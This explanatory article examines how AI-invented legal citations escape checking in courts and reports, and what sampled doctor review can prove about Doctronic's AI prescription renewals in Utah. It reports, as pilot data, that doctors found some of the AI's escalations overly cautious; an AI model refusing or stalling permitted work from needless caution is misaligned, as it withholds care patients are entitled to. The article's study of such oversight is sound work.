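In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court vacated a trial court's order in favour of a party that had apparently relied on cases invented by AI. The trial judge was the last person who could have looked the cases up before the order took effect. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the order as seemingly the first known ruling of its kind.

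### Corrections that kept the errors

In June 2026, a federal judge in Nevada sanctioned lawyers representing the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, because they failed to remove citations they knew were fake from a filing in a suit against brothels. Masnick quotes the order on the blog Techdirt. A local lawyer had used AI in drafting a motion. Both he and an NCOSE lawyer told the court that the group's own lawyers, six of whom were on the case, were supposed to double-check his citations.

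In its response, the defendant pointed out the false citations. The next brief mentioned the disputed citations, but the NCOSE lawyers responsible for reviewing it had not read the defendant's response. The brief also contained misquotations, which the defendant reported too. About a month later, the plaintiff's side filed an amended motion that an NCOSE lawyer had drafted herself. It still cited one case that does not exist and another for a point it doesn't discuss.

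At the hearing, she argued that the motion was sound without those two cases. But the team's new local lawyer admitted he could find no Nevada law supporting the argument the cases were cited for. The judge struck the false filings and ordered NCOSE and the first local lawyer's firm to pay the defendant's legal fees.

Other corrections have also removed the visible fault but left the false statement of law. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). An Oregon court called a similar correction a coverup, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer acknowledged "a serious error" in a reply brief and then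 cited more fictitious cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

### Reports without an opponent

Consulting reports have no opposing lawyer with a reason to look up every source, so an invented reference can remain until an outsider happens to check. In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that do not exist. In June 2026, the accounting firm KPMG was similarly embarrassed by hallucinations in a report about AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI...*). Firms seldom publicly disclose who reviewed such reports, which makes it harder to find out where the checking failed.

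### What a signature records

In the court cases, the people who should have checked the citations mostly assumed that someone or something else had checked them.

| | Who should have checked | What they relied on | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm's filings (2026) | The lawyer who used the AI and the lead trial lawyer | A check that the software had not made | The opposing lawyers |
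| Brief against State Farm (2025) | Lawyers at two firms | AI research passed from one firm to the other | The judge |
| Georgia order (2025) | The winning party's side and the trial judge | The citations in that party's papers | Came to light on appeal |
| Suit against Nevada brothels (2026) | A local lawyer and six NCOSE lawyers | A second check that did not catch the errors | The defendant |

A signature on a filing doesn't prevent these errors. A California appeals court held that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief" whether or not AI was used, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). That rule establishes whom to punish, but a judge can't tell from the signature whether anyone opened the sources, and so whether to trust the citations.

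Adding reviewers can leave more sources unchecked. Suppose a reviewer who knows nobody else will check leaves 30% of the sources unopened. Three equally careful reviewers who chose sources independently would together leave 2.7% unopened (0.3³). But if each relied on the other two and left 70% unopened, together they would leave 34% unopened (0.7³), more than the single reviewer. The three signatures would look the same in both cases, but a log of who opened each source would show which ones nobody had opened, before the document was filed.

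Reviewers may also have too much to read. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review becomes a formality when checking all the documents would take more time than the reviewers have. If this workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the problem by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and Naito has not fitted it to data from courts. Related evidence comes from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Some lawyers have also told judges that they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations.

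### What the count of court cases covers

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the most widely cited list of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The material is usually a fake citation but can be another kind of AI-generated argument. The database does not try to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

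Each entry is a case with one or more false citations, and many of these cases did not lead to a sanction. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, who usually have no colleague to check their work. Another 587 involved lawyers, and only 116 of those had a professional sanction recorded. An analyst at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, reviewed 117 American entries labelled as involving lawyers or their staff and found that two actually involved people without a lawyer and one was a duplicate.

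*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 cases (42%) in an October copy of the case list, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Checking that the authority exists would not catch this error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

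### What the count can't show

The count can't be converted to an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American cases in the database with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since January 2023, which gives about one in 41,000. But most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI, so the rate among AI-assisted cases must be higher. Clio, which sells legal software, acknowledges that the figure leaves out errors nobody caught.

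An error enters the database only if someone notices it and raises it with the court, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. If the parties settle before anyone looks up the citations, the error never enters the count. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is best for the United States because court information is more accessible there.

Counts for one country also vary by method. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 cases for the whole UK, but it includes suspected cases and is not limited to one year.

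The trend is just as hard to interpret. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The quarterly numbers then fell over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

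The 19% fall from the first quarter of 2026 to the third could shrink or disappear as Charlotin adds more cases from those quarters. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 250 of the earlier cases after that, though a few may date from the last two weeks of December. The 2026 figures will probably rise in the same way, especially for the most recent quarters.

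Some evidence also suggests that better models don't explain the decline in 2026. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were invented, or that paired one case's name with another's reference, fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document. However, GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so later models could still have caused the decline.

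A falling count could even mean that checking has become worse. If 1,000 filings contain invented citations one year and readers catch half of them, the count is 500. If 1,500 filings contain them the next year and overworked readers catch only 30%, the count falls to 450, while the number of undetected filings rises from 500 to 1,050.

### When nobody knows whether AI was involved

On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but she couldn't explain how they got into the brief. She told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section of the brief. The court did not decide where the citations came from, but it removed them and the arguments that depended on them, and referred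 the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence, separate from Charlotin's, nevertheless listed the case as a failure of generative AI. The tracker's rules exclude judgments that don't establish where a false citation came from. Its entry cited a real source and accurately reported the lawyer's denial, but neither supported the label.

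The lawyer's denial doesn't rule out AI either, because someone can write a passage without AI and still copy a citation that AI produced. A British prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in 2026, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-written answer, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). People also invented citations before chatbots existed, and Liu and colleagues give an example from 2009.

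In the Nebraska case *Prososki v. Regan*, a lawyer denied using AI on a brief with errors in 57 of its 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026). The court called the brief only "potentially AI-generated", as Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified", so the database is weak evidence about which AI products cause the most errors.

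### Duties to verify and whether they work

American lawyers already had to check their citations. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires them to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports their filings. Courts don't always punish a breach. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites a case in which a court declined to impose sanctions because nobody had established bad faith. According to Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska court took a stricter view, holding that lawyers' duties are the same with or without AI and that failing to verify an authority can count as knowingly misleading the court.

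American judges have issued more than 100 orders about AI, from bans on AI-generated filings to disclosure requirements, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Since December 2024, the federal court in Nebraska has required filers to certify either that no generative AI was used or that a person verified all the text it produced, Divorce.law reports. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A court can apply this rule to invented cases without establishing whether the lawyer used AI. The Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule but decided against it.

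None of these works measures whether such rules reduce errors. A good test would compare random samples of filings from similar courts that do and don't require a certificate, and look up every citation. The existing evidence is indirect. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, while judges imposed heavier penalties. But AI use was also growing, and the numbers might have risen faster without the penalties.

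Warnings and training fail with some lawyers. The Delaware lawyer who removed only the quotation marks chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer promised a court he would not cite another invented case, then cited one at the end of the next sentence. We can't tell from these cases how many other lawyers became more careful.

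Several courts have reduced or increased penalties depending on how the lawyer responded once someone found the error. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that a lesser penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their AI use and apologized when they filed their correction. This gives lawyers a much stronger reason to admit mistakes that others have found than to look for mistakes beforehand.

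Courts could also check the citations themselves. Liu and colleagues tested a GPT-5 system that searched legal databases for errors planted in excerpts from real briefs and in AI-written case summaries. It found 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its flags were correct, judging by its combined score for recall and precision. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer than in the test. The system found only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to page numbers in commercial databases. People who represent themselves, who account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database, often lack that access too.

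## Utah's AI prescription renewals: what a sample of reviewed cases can show

The false citations in those court cases came to light because an opponent or a judge happened to look them up, but Utah planned its human review in advance. In January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there, under a contract that sets how many of the AI's decisions doctors must check. Doctors check every decision at first and only a sample later, so judging whether the final stage is safe depends on how much a limited number of reviewed cases can show.

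Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for companies that want to test AI under state supervision. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title, allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 drugs it may renew include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

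### How the AI decides

A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph, then looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.

A chatbot then asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. It also checks her other medicines and supplements for harmful interactions. Such a check can leave questions about dose and timing unanswered, as in the warfarin example. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a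 Doctronic doctor.

A pharmacy record leaves out much of what a doctor would want to know. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record may add, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. For example, a hospital may have told a patient to stop a drug that the pharmacy record still shows as current. Unless the patient mentions this, the AI won't have that information.

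According to the memo, the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which require blood tests for safe use.

### What the 250 counts

Part 3C of the contract's Schedule B sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
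|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Published accounts differ on which cases doctors would review. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar version. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that they would review the first 250 patients. The commentary matches the signed text, which specifies "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and has no separate count for each class.

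Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. But under the contract, doctors review every case in phase two, and sampling starts in phase three. The office's director can amend these terms in writing, so the review process may have changed since the contract was signed.

The contract sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 reviews per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could issue renewals alone. A total of 250 patients would mean an average of little more than one per drug, and doctors may never see a renewal of some drugs during phase one.

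Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two can begin, and reaching 250 patients is not enough by itself, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one.

### From 91% agreement to 97%

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed that request. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000.

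| | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| **AI escalated the case** | **280** |
| Doctor found the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The second doctor read only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. This review could add agreements but not remove any, so it could only raise the figure of 91%.

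If a second doctor had read all 720 recommendations and been as strict as the first, that doctor would also have questioned 65 of them, the 22 that neither doctor accepted plus 43 that the first had approved. Both doctors would have approved 612 of the 720, or 85%. The same system could therefore score 85% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from both doctors or just one.

### Why agreement is not correctness

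Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, so the company was evaluating its own product. But outside doctors would also make the AI look better than it is if they missed errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewals are wrong. Doctors who caught all 20 would agree with the AI on 98% of renewals. If they caught only a third of the errors, as in the simulation with patient messages, they would agree on 99.3% and let 13 wrong renewals through.

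The doctors also judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If that information leaves out a patient's failing kidney, the AI and both doctors can all approve the same harmful renewal. Jaiswal and colleagues make the same point about escalation in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions resemble a doctor's, but it doesn't show how often the AI or the doctors are right when both lack the same records.

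A doctor's disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, either. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, cites a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged that the AI did better in 36.1% of them. In the renewal pilot, a request for more information may show only that one doctor was more cautious than another.

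### The figures to September

In October, the radio station KUER published later figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic. That is about a quarter, compared with 72% in the first results. The 72% may cover only requests that reached a decision. Some requests stop before that, for example because the drug is not on the list or the system can't read the label.

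In 13 of the reviewed renewals, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI. If doctors reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, these 13 make up at least 2.2% of the reviewed renewals. With 600 reviews, the 95% confidence interval would be 1.2% to 3.7%. If doctors reviewed all 2,317 requests, the share would be 0.6%. In phase one, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the review should have stopped all 13.

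It is unclear how serious the 13 were. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic's own analyses had rated the risk in the disagreements reported so far as minor to moderate at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By then the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. The company says it has had no adverse events, but this is also its own figure.

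Utah has started an independent review, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. That review was still under way in mid-November, so no independent findings yet confirm or contradict the company's numbers.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors by chance. If a share p of all renewals is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. At any higher error rate, a clean sample would be less likely than 1 in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

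**upper bound = 3/n**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Reviewed cases, all sound | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong renewals this allows per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 (phase two) | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,250 (both phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower. A single error in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is 1.9% for 250 cases.

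The formula assumes that the reviewed cases are a random sample of the cases to which the result will apply. The first 250 patients are not a random sample because they chose to try a new service, and according to the state's memo, nobody knows how such users differ from other patients. The system may also change. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates. A sample reviewed before such a change gives no bound for the new version, or for drugs the company adds later, such as the injectable diabetes medicines it hopes to include.

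Reviewers learn less from checking five renewals for one patient than from checking one renewal for each of five patients, because an undetected kidney problem could make several of one patient's renewals wrong at once.

One kind of drug can also have a high error rate even when the overall bound is low. If 5 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and all five renewals are sound, the exact upper bound for blood thinners is 45%. (The 3/n formula is too rough for so few cases.) If all 250 reviews were of blood thinners and found no errors, the bound would be 1.2%. A count for each class is therefore useful, but the signed text doesn't require one.

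### When reviewers miss errors

The 3/n formula also assumes that the doctors notice every error in the sample. If they notice only a fraction r of the errors, a review of n cases that finds none gives an upper bound of about 3/(rn) on the error rate.

| Share of errors that doctors notice | Upper bound after 250 clean reviews | Upper bound after 1,000 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 0.3% |
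| 60% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| One third | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| None | No bound | No bound |

The last row applies to errors that nobody could recognise from the pharmacy record and the patient's answers. A larger sample will not reveal these errors, because every reviewer has only that information.

In May, the office's memo recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their health records or offer them a free video appointment, while letting them decline both. For patients who grant access, an auditor could compare the AI's decision with the full record and count how often the record would have changed it. Patients who refuse access, some of whom have no regular doctor, may differ from those who agree, so the result may not apply to all patients.

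### Random samples and risky cases

In phase three, doctors would read 5% to 10% of renewals, when patients could already have the medicine. Suppose 10 of 10,000 renewals are dangerous and doctors read a random 10%. Each dangerous renewal has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample includes none of the ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a 5% sample, it is 60%. If the doctors read 10% but notice only a third of the dangerous renewals they see, the chance that they find none is 71%.

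In phase one in Utah, doctors saw all 13 renewals with safety concerns in advance. A 10% sample would have included one or two of them on average, with a 25% chance of including none.

Doctors can find more of the dangerous renewals by reading the riskiest cases first. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for high-risk drugs and doctors have time to review 1,000. They could choose all 1,000 at random, or read the 500 high-risk renewals and a random 500 of the other 9,500.

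| How doctors choose the 1,000 reviews | Dangerous renewals in the sample if 8 of the 10 are high-risk | Dangerous renewals in the sample if none are high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all renewals | 1 | 1 |
| All high-risk renewals, and a random 500 of the rest | 8.1 | 0.5 |

The targeted plan is far better if the doctors are right about where the dangerous renewals are, and somewhat worse if they are wrong. It also makes the estimate for ordinary drugs less precise. If the random 500 are all sound, up to 0.6% of the other 9,500 renewals, or 57, could still be dangerous. If a random sample of 1,000 were all sound, the upper limit for all 10,000 would be about 30. As in the cardiology audit, an estimate for the whole system has to weight each group by its size.

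Utah already treats some drugs as riskier than others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Alan Smith, chair of the medical licensing board, pointed out that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding. The office's memo proposed that the AI ask about bleeding and planned procedures before every renewal of three blood thinners, and escalate the case if any answer is yes. It also proposed regular doctor visits and current laboratory results for these patients. In addition, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The Inquirer confirms that Utah has since removed a drug of this type.

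The quarterly analysis of escalated cases in phase three also uses a targeted sample, but this one contains only cases that the AI escalated as doubtful. It can show that the AI is too cautious, but it can't reveal dangerous renewals that the AI approved without escalating them.

### Correcting an automatic judge with a human sample

The contract also provides for a language model to judge every patient interaction for quality and safety. Such a judge can read all 10,000 renewals, but it makes mistakes. Doctors may judge better, but they can read only a sample. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines the two. It starts from the judge's error rate for all cases, then uses the doctors' sample to correct it:

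**estimated error rate = judge's rate in all cases + (doctors' rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)**

Suppose the judge flags 260 of the 10,000 renewals as wrong, or 2.6%. Doctors then grade a random 1,000 without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Wrong, according to doctors | Sound, according to doctors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 975 | 978 |
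| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In the sample, the judge's rate is 2.2% and the doctors' is 2.0%, so the judge's rate is 0.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting that difference from 2.6% gives an estimate of 2.4%. The doctors' sample alone would have given 2.0%, because by chance it contained fewer suspicious renewals than the rest. The margin of error shrinks from about 0.8 percentage points to 0.5. Doctors working without the judge would have to read more than 2,000 renewals to be that precise.

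The gain depends on how accurate the judge is. Here it disagreed with the doctors on only 8 of the 1,000 cases. If it had disagreed on about 20, which was also the number of errors, the basic method would have been no more precise than the doctors alone. This standard is hard to meet when errors are rare. The verifier in the cardiology loop would have failed it, because it gave an estimated 774 wrong verdicts on claims that contained about 736 real errors.

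The doctors' sample must also come from the renewals the estimate covers, because a judge's error rates can change with the material, as they did when the Leiden system repaired its answers. The method corrects the judge's rate only to the doctors' standard, so the corrected estimate leaves out any danger the doctors overlook.

The judge can also help doctors find the wrong renewals. If they read all 260 flagged renewals and a random 740 of the others, the rates in the table imply that they would find about 200 of roughly 230 errors, compared with 20 in the random sample of the same size. If they weighted the two groups correctly, they could still estimate the overall error rate, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

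### The objections and the state's reply

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The 11 of its 14 members who signed complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

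The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because doctors were reviewing every decision in phase one. It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates. The state and the board have since formed a working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

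The reply is reasonable for phase one if the doctors' review is careful, but it doesn't address what happens once that review ends. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, focused on this point in June, writing that agreement rates do not, "standing alone", establish that the AI is safe for independent use. It opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems or wrongly approves or denies refills. It also warned of automation bias among the reviewers.

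The state makes a stronger argument in its memo by comparing the AI with ordinary practice instead of an ideal doctor. Covering doctors often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and pharmacists in most states may issue emergency refills from the pharmacy record alone. A missed renewal can hurt patients too. The memo cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of that problem to the difficulty of getting prescriptions, so easier renewals could prevent only some of the harm.

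The main weakness in this comparison, which the memo also acknowledges, is that the AI has only a text conversation and a pharmacy record, while an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her. The pilot covers long-term illness, where changes in laboratory results and blood pressure matter most.

No published error rate for ordinary renewals shows whether the AI is better or worse. A fair test would have independent doctors grade AI and ordinary renewals against full health records, without knowing which were which. If doctors wrongly renewed 1% of prescriptions and the AI 2%, the test would need about 2,300 renewals of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Utah patients made roughly that many requests in the pilot's first nine months.
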